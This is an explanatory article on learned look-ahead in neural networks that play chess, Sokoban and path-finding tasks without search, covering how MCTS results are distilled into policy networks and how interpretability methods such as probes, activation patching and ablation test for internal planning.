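# Learned look-ahead in game and puzzle networks that run without search

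## Policy networks, runtime search and how researchers test for look-ahead

Learned look-ahead occurs when a trained neural network represents moves it is likely to make later, or their consequences, and that representation helps determine its current move. Researchers study it mostly in games and puzzles. Chess programs have traditionally owed their strength to search, which means working through large numbers of possible continuations before choosing a move. Some neural networks now play strong chess without search. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, put these "searchless" networks at up to human master strength. They avoid the more common label "grandmaster" because the ratings behind it come from online blitz games and from tournaments between engines. One such network rates 2895 against humans in blitz on the website Lichess and 2299 against other engines.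 Nobody wrote the chess knowledge in these networks by hand, and their moves alone do not reveal how they choose them. Researchers investigate this through interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks.

Most of the evidence comes from three kinds of system. The first is Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source chess engine that combines a neural network with a search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The second is the DRC (Deep Repeating ConvLSTM), a much smaller network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) examined its internal workings. The third is large language models, which write text one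 word or piece of a word at a time. Researchers study them writing rhyming couplets, because the second line has to end in a word that rhymes with the end of the first.

### What a policy network computes

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each layer combines its inputs using weights learned in training, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result to the next layer. The intermediate numbers are called activations. A forward pass is one run from input to output. It goes through a fixed number of layers, so it takes as much computation for an easy position as for a hard one.

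A policy network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move. Many game networks have a second output as well. AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught player of chess, shogi and Go, uses a single network that returns a probability for every move and a number for the expected result, where −1 is a loss and +1 is a win (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). The policy head is the part of the network that produces the move probabilities, and the value head is the part that predicts the result.

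Either the policy head or the value head can be used to play chess without a search tree. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods. With the policy head, an agent plays the move with the highest probability, which takes one forward pass. With the value head, it runs the network on the position after each legal move and picks the move with the best value, for which the paper allows about twenty forward passes. The second method already looks one move ahead using a program outside the network. The policy head is therefore a cleaner test of look-ahead inside the network, since no other program generates future positions for it.

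Leela's network and most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a separate vector of activations for each piece of its input. The pieces are words or word-pieces in a language model and the 64 board squares in Leela. Attention heads move information between these vectors. For any two squares, a head computes a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much one square's vector receives from the other's. Feed-forward blocks then transform each vector separately. In the standard design, described in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), every head and block adds its output to the existing vector. The vector after any layer is therefore the input vector plus everything the heads and blocks have added so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and it is useful to them because they can split it into the contributions of single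 components.

A recurrent network, such as the DRC, carries a hidden state from one time step to the next and runs the same layers on it again, so its computation for a late move can build on its computation for earlier moves. The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied keeps no state between positions, so any look-ahead has to happen within one forward pass.

### What a runtime search does

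Runtime search is a separate program that explores future positions while the system is choosing a move. AlphaZero and Leela use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). It builds a tree with the present position at the root, and it grows the tree by repeated simulations, each of which goes roughly like this:

1. Start at the root and go down the tree. At each position, choose a move that has few visits so far, a high probability from the policy head and a high average value from earlier simulations.
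2. On reaching a position that is new to the tree, run the network on it. This yields a value for the position and probabilities for the moves that lead on from it.
3. Go back up the path, work the new value into the average of every move along it, and add one to each move's visit count.

When the simulations are over, the engine plays the root move with the most visits. The visit counts also serve as training targets for the network. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) describes the policy output as a "first glance" at the board, which the simulations then refine. Suppose the best move is a queen sacrifice that looks terrible at first glance, so it starts with a low probability and gets few visits. If one of those visits reaches a position with a high value, the move's average value rises, more visits follow, and it may end up as the most visited move.

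A policy network that answers at once evaluates exactly one position per move, far fewer than a search does. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero searched about 80,000 chess positions per second, against 70 million for Stockfish, a conventional engine. Their match allowed one minute per move, so AlphaZero could search nearly five million positions for each move. Searches can be far smaller. The Leela games that Monroe and colleagues used as training data had a budget of 600 tree positions per move.

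### Heuristics or future moves

A policy network could find a strong move by using heuristics, which are rules of thumb about the present position, or by computing with the moves that follow. Jenner and colleagues illustrate heuristics with the knight fork, an attack by one knight on two pieces at once. Forks are often good, and a network could learn to favour them from their geometry alone, without computing anything about what happens next. Playing strength does not show which method a network uses, because a large enough store of heuristics would produce many of the same moves.

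There are reasons to expect either look-ahead or a collection of heuristics. Human players and hand-written engines both look ahead. But Jenner and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that networks with a residual stream tend to add up the results of many shallow computations, which is roughly what one would expect from a collection of heuristics. A network could also do both, depending on the position.

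In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told Filan that the team counted it as look-ahead if Leela's network represents moves it is likely to make a little way into the future and uses them to decide on its present move. They would ideally have found a clear search tree inside the network, but settled for this much broader definition. At least two algorithms fit it. A network could start from a checkmate it might reach and work back to the move that prepares it. It could also take the candidate moves one by one, find good follow-ups to each, and judge the candidates by those.

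Here, a "move" is one action by one player, which chess players call a half-move or ply. The player whose turn it is at the start of a puzzle makes the 1st and 3rd moves, and the opponent makes the 2nd. The principal variation is the best line of play for both sides.

For Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote down three definitions that are useful well beyond it.

- A *plan* is a sequence of future actions.
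- A plan is *causally represented* if it meets two conditions. Prediction: a simple model, such as logistic regression, can read the plan from the network's present state with sufficient accuracy. In symbols, a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k), where z_t is the network's state now, s_k is a possible later state of the puzzle, m is the simple model and a_k is the action at that later point. Causality: changing z_t changes the actions in the way that m predicts.
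- *Search* is a process that generates several possible plans, complete or partial, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value. The evaluation can be rough. A network that searches need not work out exact future positions.

In the literal sense, any agent that keeps acting has a plan, so the word is informative only when the network itself represents the sequence of actions. It is more important to distinguish search from a represented plan that causally affects the network's actions.

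A hypothetical delivery robot works in a building with a dozen corridor junctions. Its memory holds one arrow per junction, showing the turn it will take there, and it fills in the arrows by looking up the destination in a table of routes. An engineer who reads the arrows can predict every turn. If she flips the arrow at junction 7 from left to right, the robot turns right when it gets there. So the robot has a causally represented plan. It does not search, though, because its memory only ever contained one route, which it never scored. A robot that searched would write out at least two routes, estimate the time for each and keep the faster one. The two robots could look identical to someone who only watched them move.

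The robot with the table does not even look ahead in Jenner's sense, because its turn at junction 1 depends only on the arrow for junction 1. It would be looking ahead if a blocked corridor beyond junction 7 changed the later arrows, and those changed the arrow at junction 1. That still would not be search unless the robot also considered a second route. Jenner and colleagues make the same distinction and would call it search if several lines of play were compared.

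### Reading and changing activations

Researchers can record any activation in a network and overwrite it during a forward pass. Probes and the logit lens only read activations, while patching, ablation and steering change them so that researchers can measure the effect on the output. Claims about causes therefore need evidence from these interventions.

A probe is a small model, often a linear one, that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's activations, such as the square on which the 3rd move will land. If the probe does well on positions outside its training data, the activations contain that information in an accessible form. The network may still not use it. The information could be left over from earlier processing, or the probe could be detecting something that only correlates with the 3rd move. A probe with too much capacity can also compute the answer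 itself instead of reading it from the activations. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and, for comparison, train the same probe on random labels or on a network with random weights.

Probes can detect information that a network does not use and miss information that it does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from activations that no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, swapping certain activations flipped the answer even though probes recovered little from them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, and confirming those by other means such as interventions.

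The logit lens passes a middle layer's activations straight to the output head and gives the move that the network would favour if it stopped there. Applying it at every layer shows how the favoured move changes through the network. The results can mislead because the output head was trained on final-layer activations, and a middle layer may hold its information in another format. Barez and colleagues also stress that the lens is correlational. A move that shows up at layer 8 may not affect what the later layers compute.

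Activation patching uses a clean position and a corrupted version with a small change, such as an extra pawn. The researcher runs the network on both, stores the activations, then reruns the clean position with one activation swapped for its corrupted counterpart, for instance the vector for one square at one layer. If the probability of the right move falls sharply, the output depended on something in that activation that differed between the two boards. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that putting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while putting a clean one into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. The corruption must also be chosen carefully, because a large one, such as removing a queen, changes activations all over the network and so gives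 no specific evidence about look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues therefore looked for small changes that alter the best move but should have little effect on shallow heuristics.

Patching can show that a network's output depends on a particular component, but it does not identify the algorithm the network uses. Different circuits can produce the same effect, for example through redundant pathways. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes this point about interpretability claims in general.

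Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero, though *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, also lists average and random values as substitutes. The component can be a whole attention head or a single attention weight between two squares. A large drop in performance suggests that the network relied on the component. But zeroing can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, which *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for interpretability, describes as a limitation of zero ablation in particular. Some of the drop may come from this unusual state, so researchers compare it with the drops caused by ablations elsewhere in the network. If performance doesn't drop, that is only weak evidence that the network didn't use the component, since the same information may reach the output by another route.

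Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations: h′ = h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. The direction can come from a probe's weights, or from the difference between the average activations in two kinds of situation. If the behaviour shifts as expected, the direction has a causal influence on it. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, steer single features of a Leela network. They mostly set α to −1, which subtracts the feature's own contribution and is close to an ablation. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that steering too strongly can make a network behave randomly. Steering that works may also act through several features at once. Like patching, it gives evidence of influence but does not explain the mechanism.

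Researchers measure the effects of these interventions on different scales. Lin and colleagues use the change in the move's probability, while Jenner and colleagues use the change in its log odds. For a move with probability p, the log odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero at 50%. A log-odds reduction of 1.5 divides the odds by about 4.5, which lowers a move's probability from 50% to 18%, from 90% to 67%, or from 99% to 96%. The network can therefore still play the same move in many positions even when the average log-odds reduction is large.

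## How the results of a search are trained into a network

In AlphaZero and Leela, training pushes the policy head to reproduce the results of MCTS in one forward pass.

### The self-play loop

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced the method in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go from random play. AlphaZero uses nearly the same loop for chess:

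1. The program plays against itself. At each position s it runs MCTS with the current network. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero 800 simulations per move during training.
2. It converts the visit counts at the root into probabilities, π(a|s) ∝ N(s,a)^(1/τ), where N(s,a) is the number of simulations that went through move a. The temperature τ controls how strongly the most visited move dominates. The program draws its move from these probabilities.
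3. When the game ends, the program stores every position with its π and the final result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights θ so that its move probabilities p come closer to π and its predicted result v comes closer to z.
5. The updated network guides the searches in the next games.

The loss in step 4 has three terms:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a) + c‖θ‖²

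The first term of the loss trains the value head. The middle term, the cross-entropy between the search's probabilities and the network's, distills the search into the policy head. The last term keeps the weights small.

Training on search results works because the search's move probabilities, π, usually favour much stronger moves than the network's own probabilities, p. The AlphaGo Zero paper therefore calls MCTS a "policy improvement operator". Moving the network closer to π makes the next search stronger, and that search provides a better training target. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess in this way.

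### A worked example

Suppose a position has three legal moves: A is a safe recapture, B is a quiet king move, and C is a rook sacrifice. The network rates A highest at first, but the search finds that C leads to positions with high values.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's probability p | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Visits after 800 simulations | 160 | 80 | 560 |
| Target π with τ = 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
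| Target π with τ = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.91 |

With τ = 1, each move's target probability is its share of the visits. Setting τ = 0.5 squares the counts before the shares are calculated, so C, the most-visited move, gets nearly all the probability. As τ approaches zero, C's probability approaches 1.

For τ = 1 the cross-entropy is

−(0.20 ln 0.60 + 0.10 ln 0.30 + 0.70 ln 0.10) ≈ 0.10 + 0.12 + 1.61 = 1.83.

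Almost all of the loss comes from the sacrifice, C, to which the network gave a probability of 10% and the search 70%. The gradient for each move's raw score (its value before the network converts scores to probabilities) is the network's probability minus the search's, p − π, which is +0.40 for A, +0.20 for B and −0.60 for C. Gradient descent moves each score in the direction opposite to its gradient, so it lowers the scores of A and B and raises C's. If the network later outputs 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60, the loss falls to 0.83. Its minimum is 0.80, reached when p equals π.

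### What the target leaves out

The policy head's target for this position is three numbers. They do not include the reply the search predicted to the sacrifice, the continuation that made the sacrifice good, or the lines that failed. A search that explored different lines could end with the same counts and produce the same loss.

The loss depends only on the network's outputs, so a network that relies on heuristics and one that looks ahead have the same loss if they output the same probabilities. Either network has to approximate the result of 800 simulations in a single forward pass. If a network does look ahead, it learned to do so by gradient descent, without examples of the search's steps.

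Training gives some indirect help with learning look-ahead. Later positions from the same game are also training examples, so the same weights learn to play a checkmate once it is available. A network could reuse that knowledge two moves earlier, though no term in the loss requires it to.

### How Leela's networks were made

*On the Road to Perfection?* (2021), a study of Leela's endgame play, distinguishes two kinds of Leela network. "T" networks learn from their own self-play, as AlphaZero does, and "J" networks learn from records of the T networks' games. The J networks were stronger, and Leela used them in tournaments.

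Jenner and colleagues studied T82-768x15x24h, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Despite the T in its name, it was trained by supervised learning on MCTS data that an earlier model had produced. A search therefore shaped its training targets, but that search used the earlier model.

Jenner and colleagues then modified the network. The original takes the current position and the seven before it as input, which is awkward for activation patching because every corrupted board would need a plausible corrupted history. Leaving the history out usually made little difference, but in some positions it changed the output a lot for no clear reason. They therefore fine-tuned the network until it behaved the same with or without a history. The fine-tuned network was as strong as the original, both on puzzles and in games against it. They also report anecdotal evidence that some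 attention heads they had already interpreted kept their functions.

Such networks learn from huge datasets. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe, 2024) describes a 243-million-parameter network whose dataset held 500 million self-play games of roughly 200 positions each. Training used around 15 billion of these roughly 100 billion positions. The network showed no overfitting, which Monroe attributes to the size of the dataset.

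For their later Chessformer network, Monroe and colleagues used games from a Leela self-play run of April 2024, keeping only those played after the run's strength had levelled off. Training on a fixed set of games avoids the most computationally demanding part of the AlphaZero process, self-play, which typically takes hundreds of network evaluations per position. In an early experiment, they found that students trained on games generated by search with convolutional networks were virtually as strong as students trained on games generated with transformers. They conclude that the teacher's strength matters far more than the kind of network its search uses. This is to be expected if the student learns only from the search's results and not from the teacher network's internal computation.

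### Learning from Stockfish's evaluations

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, distilled a different kind of search, that of the chess engine Stockfish 16. They had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position from 10 million human games on Lichess. This gave 15.3 billion move values, each an estimated chance of winning. The annotation would have taken about 8,864 days on a single processor thread.

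Their main network takes a position and one candidate move and predicts Stockfish's value for that move. They train it as a classifier, dividing the range from 0% to 100% into 128 bins and spreading each label slightly over neighbouring bins. The loss is the cross-entropy −Σ y(z) ln q(z), summed over the bins z, where y is the smoothed label and q is the network's predicted distribution. To play, a program outside the network runs it once for each legal move, computes the mean of each predicted distribution and picks the move with the highest mean.

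A network trained on Stockfish's values evaluates one move at a time, and it differs from Leela's policy head in two ways that matter for look-ahead. First, Stockfish's labels give a separate value for each move, even the bad ones, whereas a visit count shows how much of its effort the search spent on a move and so gives little information about a bad move beyond its low count. Second, moves are compared outside the network. The network may still need to represent what follows a candidate move, because Stockfish's value depends on a search of the continuations. But as with visit counts, the label holds only the result of that search.

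Memorization does not explain how well the largest network plays, because most of the boards it was tested on do not appear in its training set. The overlap is 14.7% for the ordinary test set, mostly positions from very early in the game, and 1.33% for the puzzle test.

### Playing strength without search

Elo ratings express relative playing strength. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75% against them. Rating differences are meaningful within a pool of players who have met each other or shared opponents. The table collects ratings from four pools, including one from *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which describes a self-play system built on limited computing power.

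| Pool | Network | One forward pass | One-move value lookup | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues | AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 (400 simulations) |
| Ruoss and colleagues | Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 (400 simulations) |
| Ruoss and colleagues | Their 270M-parameter network | – | 2299 | – |
| Monroe and colleagues | Older convolutional Leela network | 2096 | 2168 | – |
| Monroe and colleagues | Chessformer (Leela-CF) | 2374 | 2466 | – |
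| *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* | Its final network | 1658 | – | 3251 (100,000 searches) |
| Silver and colleagues, for Go | AlphaGo Zero | 3055 | – | 5185 (5 seconds per move) |

Search adds a lot of strength in every rating pool where it was tested. Just 400 simulations raise Leela's rating by 566 points and AlphaZero's by 693. Further search adds less. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, the last tenfold increase in search, from 10,000 to 100,000, added only 137 points. A network can still be strong without search. AlphaGo Zero's network alone came within 90 points of AlphaGo Fan, the earlier program that used search to beat the European Go champion in 2015.

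The strongest search-free chess networks measured in 2026 are versions of Chessformer. Leela-CF, using only its policy head, has a rating of 2374 ± 37 and solves 93.5% of 10,000 puzzles. It is rated higher than Ruoss and colleagues' largest network and uses about 1/56 of the computation per move. With a one-move value lookup, it reaches 2466 ± 36 and 97.2%. Miłosz and colleagues conclude that Leela-CF is BT4, a network which the Leela project has released, because the two match in every published dimension and in puzzle accuracy. They therefore take 2374 as BT4's rating, and their fine-tuning has since raised it by at most about 17 points.

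These ratings are weak evidence of how the networks would do against people. Ruoss and colleagues' network is rated 2895 against humans but 2299 against engines. Between two players in one pool, that gap of 596 points would mean the stronger scores about 97%. For their tournament, Ruoss and colleagues fixed the network's rating at 2299, its Lichess rating against bots, and rated every other engine relative to it. Monroe and colleagues anchored their scale to the same number. If both teams had used the rating against humans instead, Leela-CF's policy head would be rated 2970 for the same play.

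There is little other evidence of how well these networks play against humans. Miłosz and colleagues know of only one record outside online blitz, a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100, and no one has tested the networks at classical time controls. Jenner and colleagues cite a Lichess bot that uses the same kind of network as their look-ahead study, plays from Leela's policy head alone, and has passed 2600 in blitz and rapid. The network they studied is slightly larger than the bot's and probably somewhat stronger. The 2292 in the table may not apply to the network they studied, because Ruoss and colleagues describe their Leela network as convolutional, although they also call it T82.

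### Imitating a search and playing without one

Even a network that copied MCTS's visit counts perfectly would not play as well as possible without search. Miłosz and colleagues attribute this to two mismatches, one in the training target and one in the positions.

The visit counts favour moves that are good for a player who will search again next turn. Suppose the rook sacrifice in the worked example wins only if the player follows it with one exact 3rd move. A search would find that move, but a network playing without search might find it 40% of the time and lose otherwise, for an expected score of 0.40. If the safe recapture has an expected score of 0.55 for the same network, it should recapture, but the target still puts 70% on the sacrifice.

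The counts are also noisy. MCTS keeps returning to any move with a sizeable initial probability until its visit count catches up, and AlphaZero adds random noise to the root probabilities during training so that its games explore more. Some visits therefore reflect exploration more than the quality of the move. Cross-entropy trains the network to reproduce this spread, because the loss rises sharply when the network gives a probability close to zero to a move that the search visited often. The spread is useful when the network guides a search, which can check several candidates. But a network without search simply plays its top move, and the loss is poor at separating close candidates. If the target probabilities for A, B and C are 0.44, 0.10 and 0.46, a network that swaps the values for A and C raises its loss by less than 0.001 but plays A instead of C.

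The second mismatch is between the positions in the training data and those the network reaches in its own games. The training games come from players that search, and those players rarely make some of the mistakes the network makes. Each mistake can lead to positions that are scarce in the training data, where the network is more likely to make another. Imitation learning researchers call this covariate shift. The network of Ruoss and colleagues has a different version of the problem because its training positions come from human games.

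Miłosz and colleagues deliberately created an extreme case by fine-tuning BT4 on puzzle solutions alone. The network got better at puzzles it had not seen but lost about 258 rating points in full games. Puzzles differ from ordinary play much more than games played with search do, so the experiment demonstrates the danger but doesn't measure how much the usual mismatch weakens play.

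## Path-finding networks whose learned algorithm has been read out

If Leela's network looks ahead, it learned to do so without examples of the steps of a search. Researchers can more easily investigate whether a network with a fixed number of layers can learn to look ahead this way outside chess. Several groups have trained small transformers to find paths through trees and graphs, then worked out much of the algorithm the trained network runs.

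### Climbing a tree from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a network to find the path from the root of a tree to a given leaf, a node with no children. Each tree has 16 nodes, each with at most two children. The network receives a shuffled list of the tree's edges, then the goal leaf, then the root, and outputs one node of the path per forward pass. It has 6 layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters, roughly a ninetieth the size of the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right on 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. Memorization cannot explain this accuracy, because the training set contained only a small fraction of the possible trees.

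The trained network finds the path by working up the tree from the goal, which Brinkmann and colleagues call backward chaining. Every node has only one parent, so this direction involves no choices. Working down from the root would require choosing between two children at every fork, which is hard when the goal lies several edges further down.

In a small example tree, the root A has children B and C. B has children D and E, C has children F and G, and F has one child, H. The goal is H, so the first correct output is C.

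1. Layer 1 assembles the edges. The input lists the edge from F to H as two separate tokens (pieces of input), and the attention head copies F into H's vector, which then represents the whole edge. The head also copies the goal, H, into the last position of the input, where the network produces its output.
2. In layer 2, the head at the last position attends to the edge that ends in H and copies in the other end, F.
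3. In layer 3, it attends to the edge that ends in F and copies in C.
4. In layer 4, it attends to the edge that ends in C and copies in A, the root, which completes the climb.

The last position now holds the chain H, F, C, A. C is next to A, so the network outputs C. It then runs again with C added to the input. Since the first layer only prepares the edges, the other five layers can climb at most five edges.

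Probes support the first step. Before layer 1, a linear probe could read almost nothing, but after it the probe could perfectly read each edge from the position of its lower node and the goal from the last position. For the climb, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing, a form of patching that tests what an activation represents, whereas ordinary patching would have shown only that the heads matter. If the head in layer 3 writes "the node two edges above the goal", its output should be interchangeable with the same head's output on any other tree that has the same node in that place. They made such swaps for each head, and the network kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five edges.

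Backward chaining is look-ahead in Jenner's sense, and it resembles working back from a possible checkmate in chess. But it isn't search as Taufeeque and colleagues define it, because the network never compares two plans. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) point out in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that trees, like those in this task, have at most one path between any two nodes, which largely removes the need for genuine search.

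### When the goal is too far away

Some paths in the 16-node trees are longer than five edges. Suppose H in the example has a line of nodes J, K, L and M below it, and the goal is M. The root is now seven edges above the goal, and the climb from M only reaches F by layer 6, which is not far enough to choose between B and C.

The network partly solves this by running other climbs at the same time. It runs them at positions whose contents it no longer needs, such as the commas in the edge list. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. If one of these climbs starts from H, it can hold the chain H, F, C, A by layer 4. When the main climb reaches H in layer 5, the two chains overlap, so layer 6 can copy the rest of the route in one step.

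A probe could read the expected sub-paths from the register tokens after layer 4, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.93. Brinkmann and colleagues then replaced the activations at these positions with activations from another tree. This had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away and very little at five, but it clearly hurt performance beyond that. So the network uses the stored sub-paths when the goal is too far away for the single climb to reach.

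Part of its performance on long paths comes from a heuristic instead. The last two layers raise the scores of the current node's non-leaf children. This is a sensible guess when the goal is far away, since the next node on the path cannot be a leaf, and it is especially useful here because long paths in these trees have fewer forks. The heads do this without tracing any route. They attend to every edge except those that leave the current node, and each of these edges lowers the score of its child node and raises the score of its parent node. As a result, the scores of leaves fall, the scores of the current node's non-leaf children rise, and the effects on most other nodes roughly cancel.

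The 99.7% accuracy alone doesn't show that the network combines an exact method with a guess. The analysis is also incomplete, because Brinkmann and colleagues trained the network on shuffled edge lists but analysed only inputs that list the edges from the leaves upwards. Their preliminary look at other orders suggested similar mechanisms with different register tokens.

### Merging sets of reachable nodes

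Climbing one edge per layer uses up layers quickly. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) found a method that can search much further with the same number of layers. They trained six-layer transformers on directed graphs without loops, where a node can have several parents and a path can lead to a dead end. Given the edges, a start and a goal, the network must output the next node on a path to the goal.

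One measure of a puzzle's difficulty is its "lookahead", the length of the correct path or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter. If the correct path has nine edges but every wrong branch ends after two, the lookahead is only two, because the network can find the answer by elimination.

In the algorithm they identified, the vector for each node stores a set of nodes that can be reached from it. At each layer, a node's position copies the set of a node at the edge of its own set and merges the two. In a chain of nodes numbered 1 to 9, layer 1 extends node 1's set to node 2, node 2's to node 3, and so on. Layer 2 merges node 2's set into node 1's, so node 1 now reaches node 3. Node 3 has reached node 5 in the same way, so layer 3 takes node 1 to node 5, and layer 4 takes it to node 9. The reach is therefore 1, 2, 4 and then 8 edges. At that rate six layers could cover 32 edges,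 while a single backward climb would cover five in the same number of layers. The algorithm is faster because it does the same work for every node at once, including irrelevant ones.

This algorithm is closer to search than backward chaining is. If each node stores the nodes reachable from it, the network in effect finds which of the start's children can reach the goal, which is a crude evaluation of several candidates. But Saparov and colleagues note that each node could instead store the nodes that lead to it. The network may then need only the set stored at the goal, without evaluating the candidates separately. Neither version generates whole plans and scores them.

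Saparov and colleagues reconstructed the network's computation without having to assume the algorithm in advance. For each puzzle, they set individual attention weights to zero or to a large value and recorded which changes made the answer worse. They then altered parts of the input to see what information each important weight depended on. They counted a puzzle as explained only if an unbroken series of merges carried every node on the path into the final position. They checked 2,000 puzzles, and the algorithm explained almost all of them in the well-trained networks. The method did not find the algorithm in an untrained network. The trained networks may still use other algorithms or heuristics alongside it on some puzzles.

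The trained networks do not use the algorithm to the full, as many merges joined smaller sets than the largest ones available. This does not hurt performance in training, because six layers are more than these graphs need, but it limits how far the networks generalize to longer lookaheads. A network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 also handled 13 and 14 but failed on longer ones.

For each maximum graph size, Saparov and colleagues trained 14 eight-layer networks from different random starting weights. As the graphs grew, the fraction of networks that learned the task dropped towards zero. Making the networks bigger did not reliably help. The networks also struggled on larger graphs when they could write out a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before backing up to try another, even though this version needed only a constant number of layers.

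Learning the algorithm seems to be the hard part, since the architecture can represent it. Ma and Sojoudi proved that for any k ≥ 3 there are weights that let a k-layer transformer look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is 9 steps for six layers and 129 for ten. They also proved that training on suitable data can produce a depth-first search, but only for a two-layer network that writes out its steps.

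### Whether training finds the algorithm

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) show how a network can learn a shortcut even when it has enough layers for the right algorithm. Their networks must determine whether a path connects each pair of nodes in a graph. In a simplified transformer, the distance covered can triple at each layer. Two nodes can attend to each other if their known neighbourhoods overlap, so they can be up to two neighbourhood radii apart, and copying the other node's neighbourhood adds a third. With L layers, the network can handle distances of up to 3^L, and Ye and colleagues proved that it can't be perfect beyond that if its weights are non-negative.

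An ordinary two-layer transformer trained on random 20-node graphs was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but it got almost no graphs made of two separate ten-node chains completely right. Two layers should have been enough, since no two nodes in such a chain are more than nine edges apart. An analysis of a simplified transformer explains the failure. Its weights split into one part that follows edges and another that counts neighbours and predicts that two nodes with many neighbours are connected. Counting works well on random graphs, and training strengthens the counting part when a graph contains connected nodes too far apart for the edge-following part to link. Removing those graphs from the training data was enough for the ordinary transformer to solve the chains as well.

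The examples in the training data can decide which method a network learns. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested this with star graphs, in which several branches of equal length run out from the start and the goal is at the end of one. The network has to name the first node on the branch that leads to the goal. Nothing near the start shows which branch that is, and tracing a branch only partway earns no credit. Each network was trained on a single branch length.

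A small transformer trained from scratch learned to handle three steps but failed at four. The large language models GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five after fine-tuning. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026 that Xu and colleagues could only prompt with examples, reached seven without writing out any reasoning. These figures are generous because a model passed if it did detectably better than chance with at least one of the tested numbers of branches. In the small transformer, attention again ran backward from the goal in most of the cases it solved.

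Models trained on five-step problems could go on to solve problems of up to eight steps, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never rose above chance, even though the networks were able to carry out computations of that length. Xu and colleagues think Saparov's networks got so much further because their training data mixed shallow and deep problems, and the shallow ones taught a step that the deep ones repeat. Training on whole chess games offers a similar mixture.

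The training objective also affects whether a network learns to find paths. Language models normally learn to predict the next token while seeing the correct tokens before it. On a star graph, a network that sees the correct first node only has to follow single edges from there, so it can predict most of the path without learning to choose a branch. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that such networks stayed at 50% accuracy on graphs with two branches. Training the network to predict one extra token ahead raised this to 100%. In a two-layer version, the first layer attended to the goal and the second recovered the node before it. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) also attributes the failure to a shortcut that absorbs the training signal, and gives several other training changes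 that make the task solvable.

A network can also find paths without tracing them. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to predict shortest paths in graphs of up to 10 nodes. The networks learned something like a map, with coordinates that reflect the graph's overall structure. From this, Cohen and colleagues derived an algorithm that uses the coordinates to pick each next node greedily. Picking a node this way doesn't require representing later steps, so it would not count as look-ahead. A map may also explain why the transformers in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) were nearly perfect on grids but generalized poorly to disconnected chains, which have no such simple layout. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) found internal maps in maze-solving networks and confirmed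 by intervention that they affect the output. This is evidence that the networks represent the maze, which is a weaker finding than evidence that they represent a route through it.

### From a listed graph to a chess position

Together, the tree and graph networks show that one forward pass can trace a route several steps long and work on many parts of it in parallel. But these networks are small and trained for a single task, and chess is harder in ways that affect the algorithm.

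A path-finding network receives the goal and every node and edge as input, whereas a chess network receives only the current position. The chess network has to work out which moves are legal and where they lead, without being given a future position to aim for. The opponent also chooses every second move, so the player needs an answer to each possible reply, not just one path to a good position.

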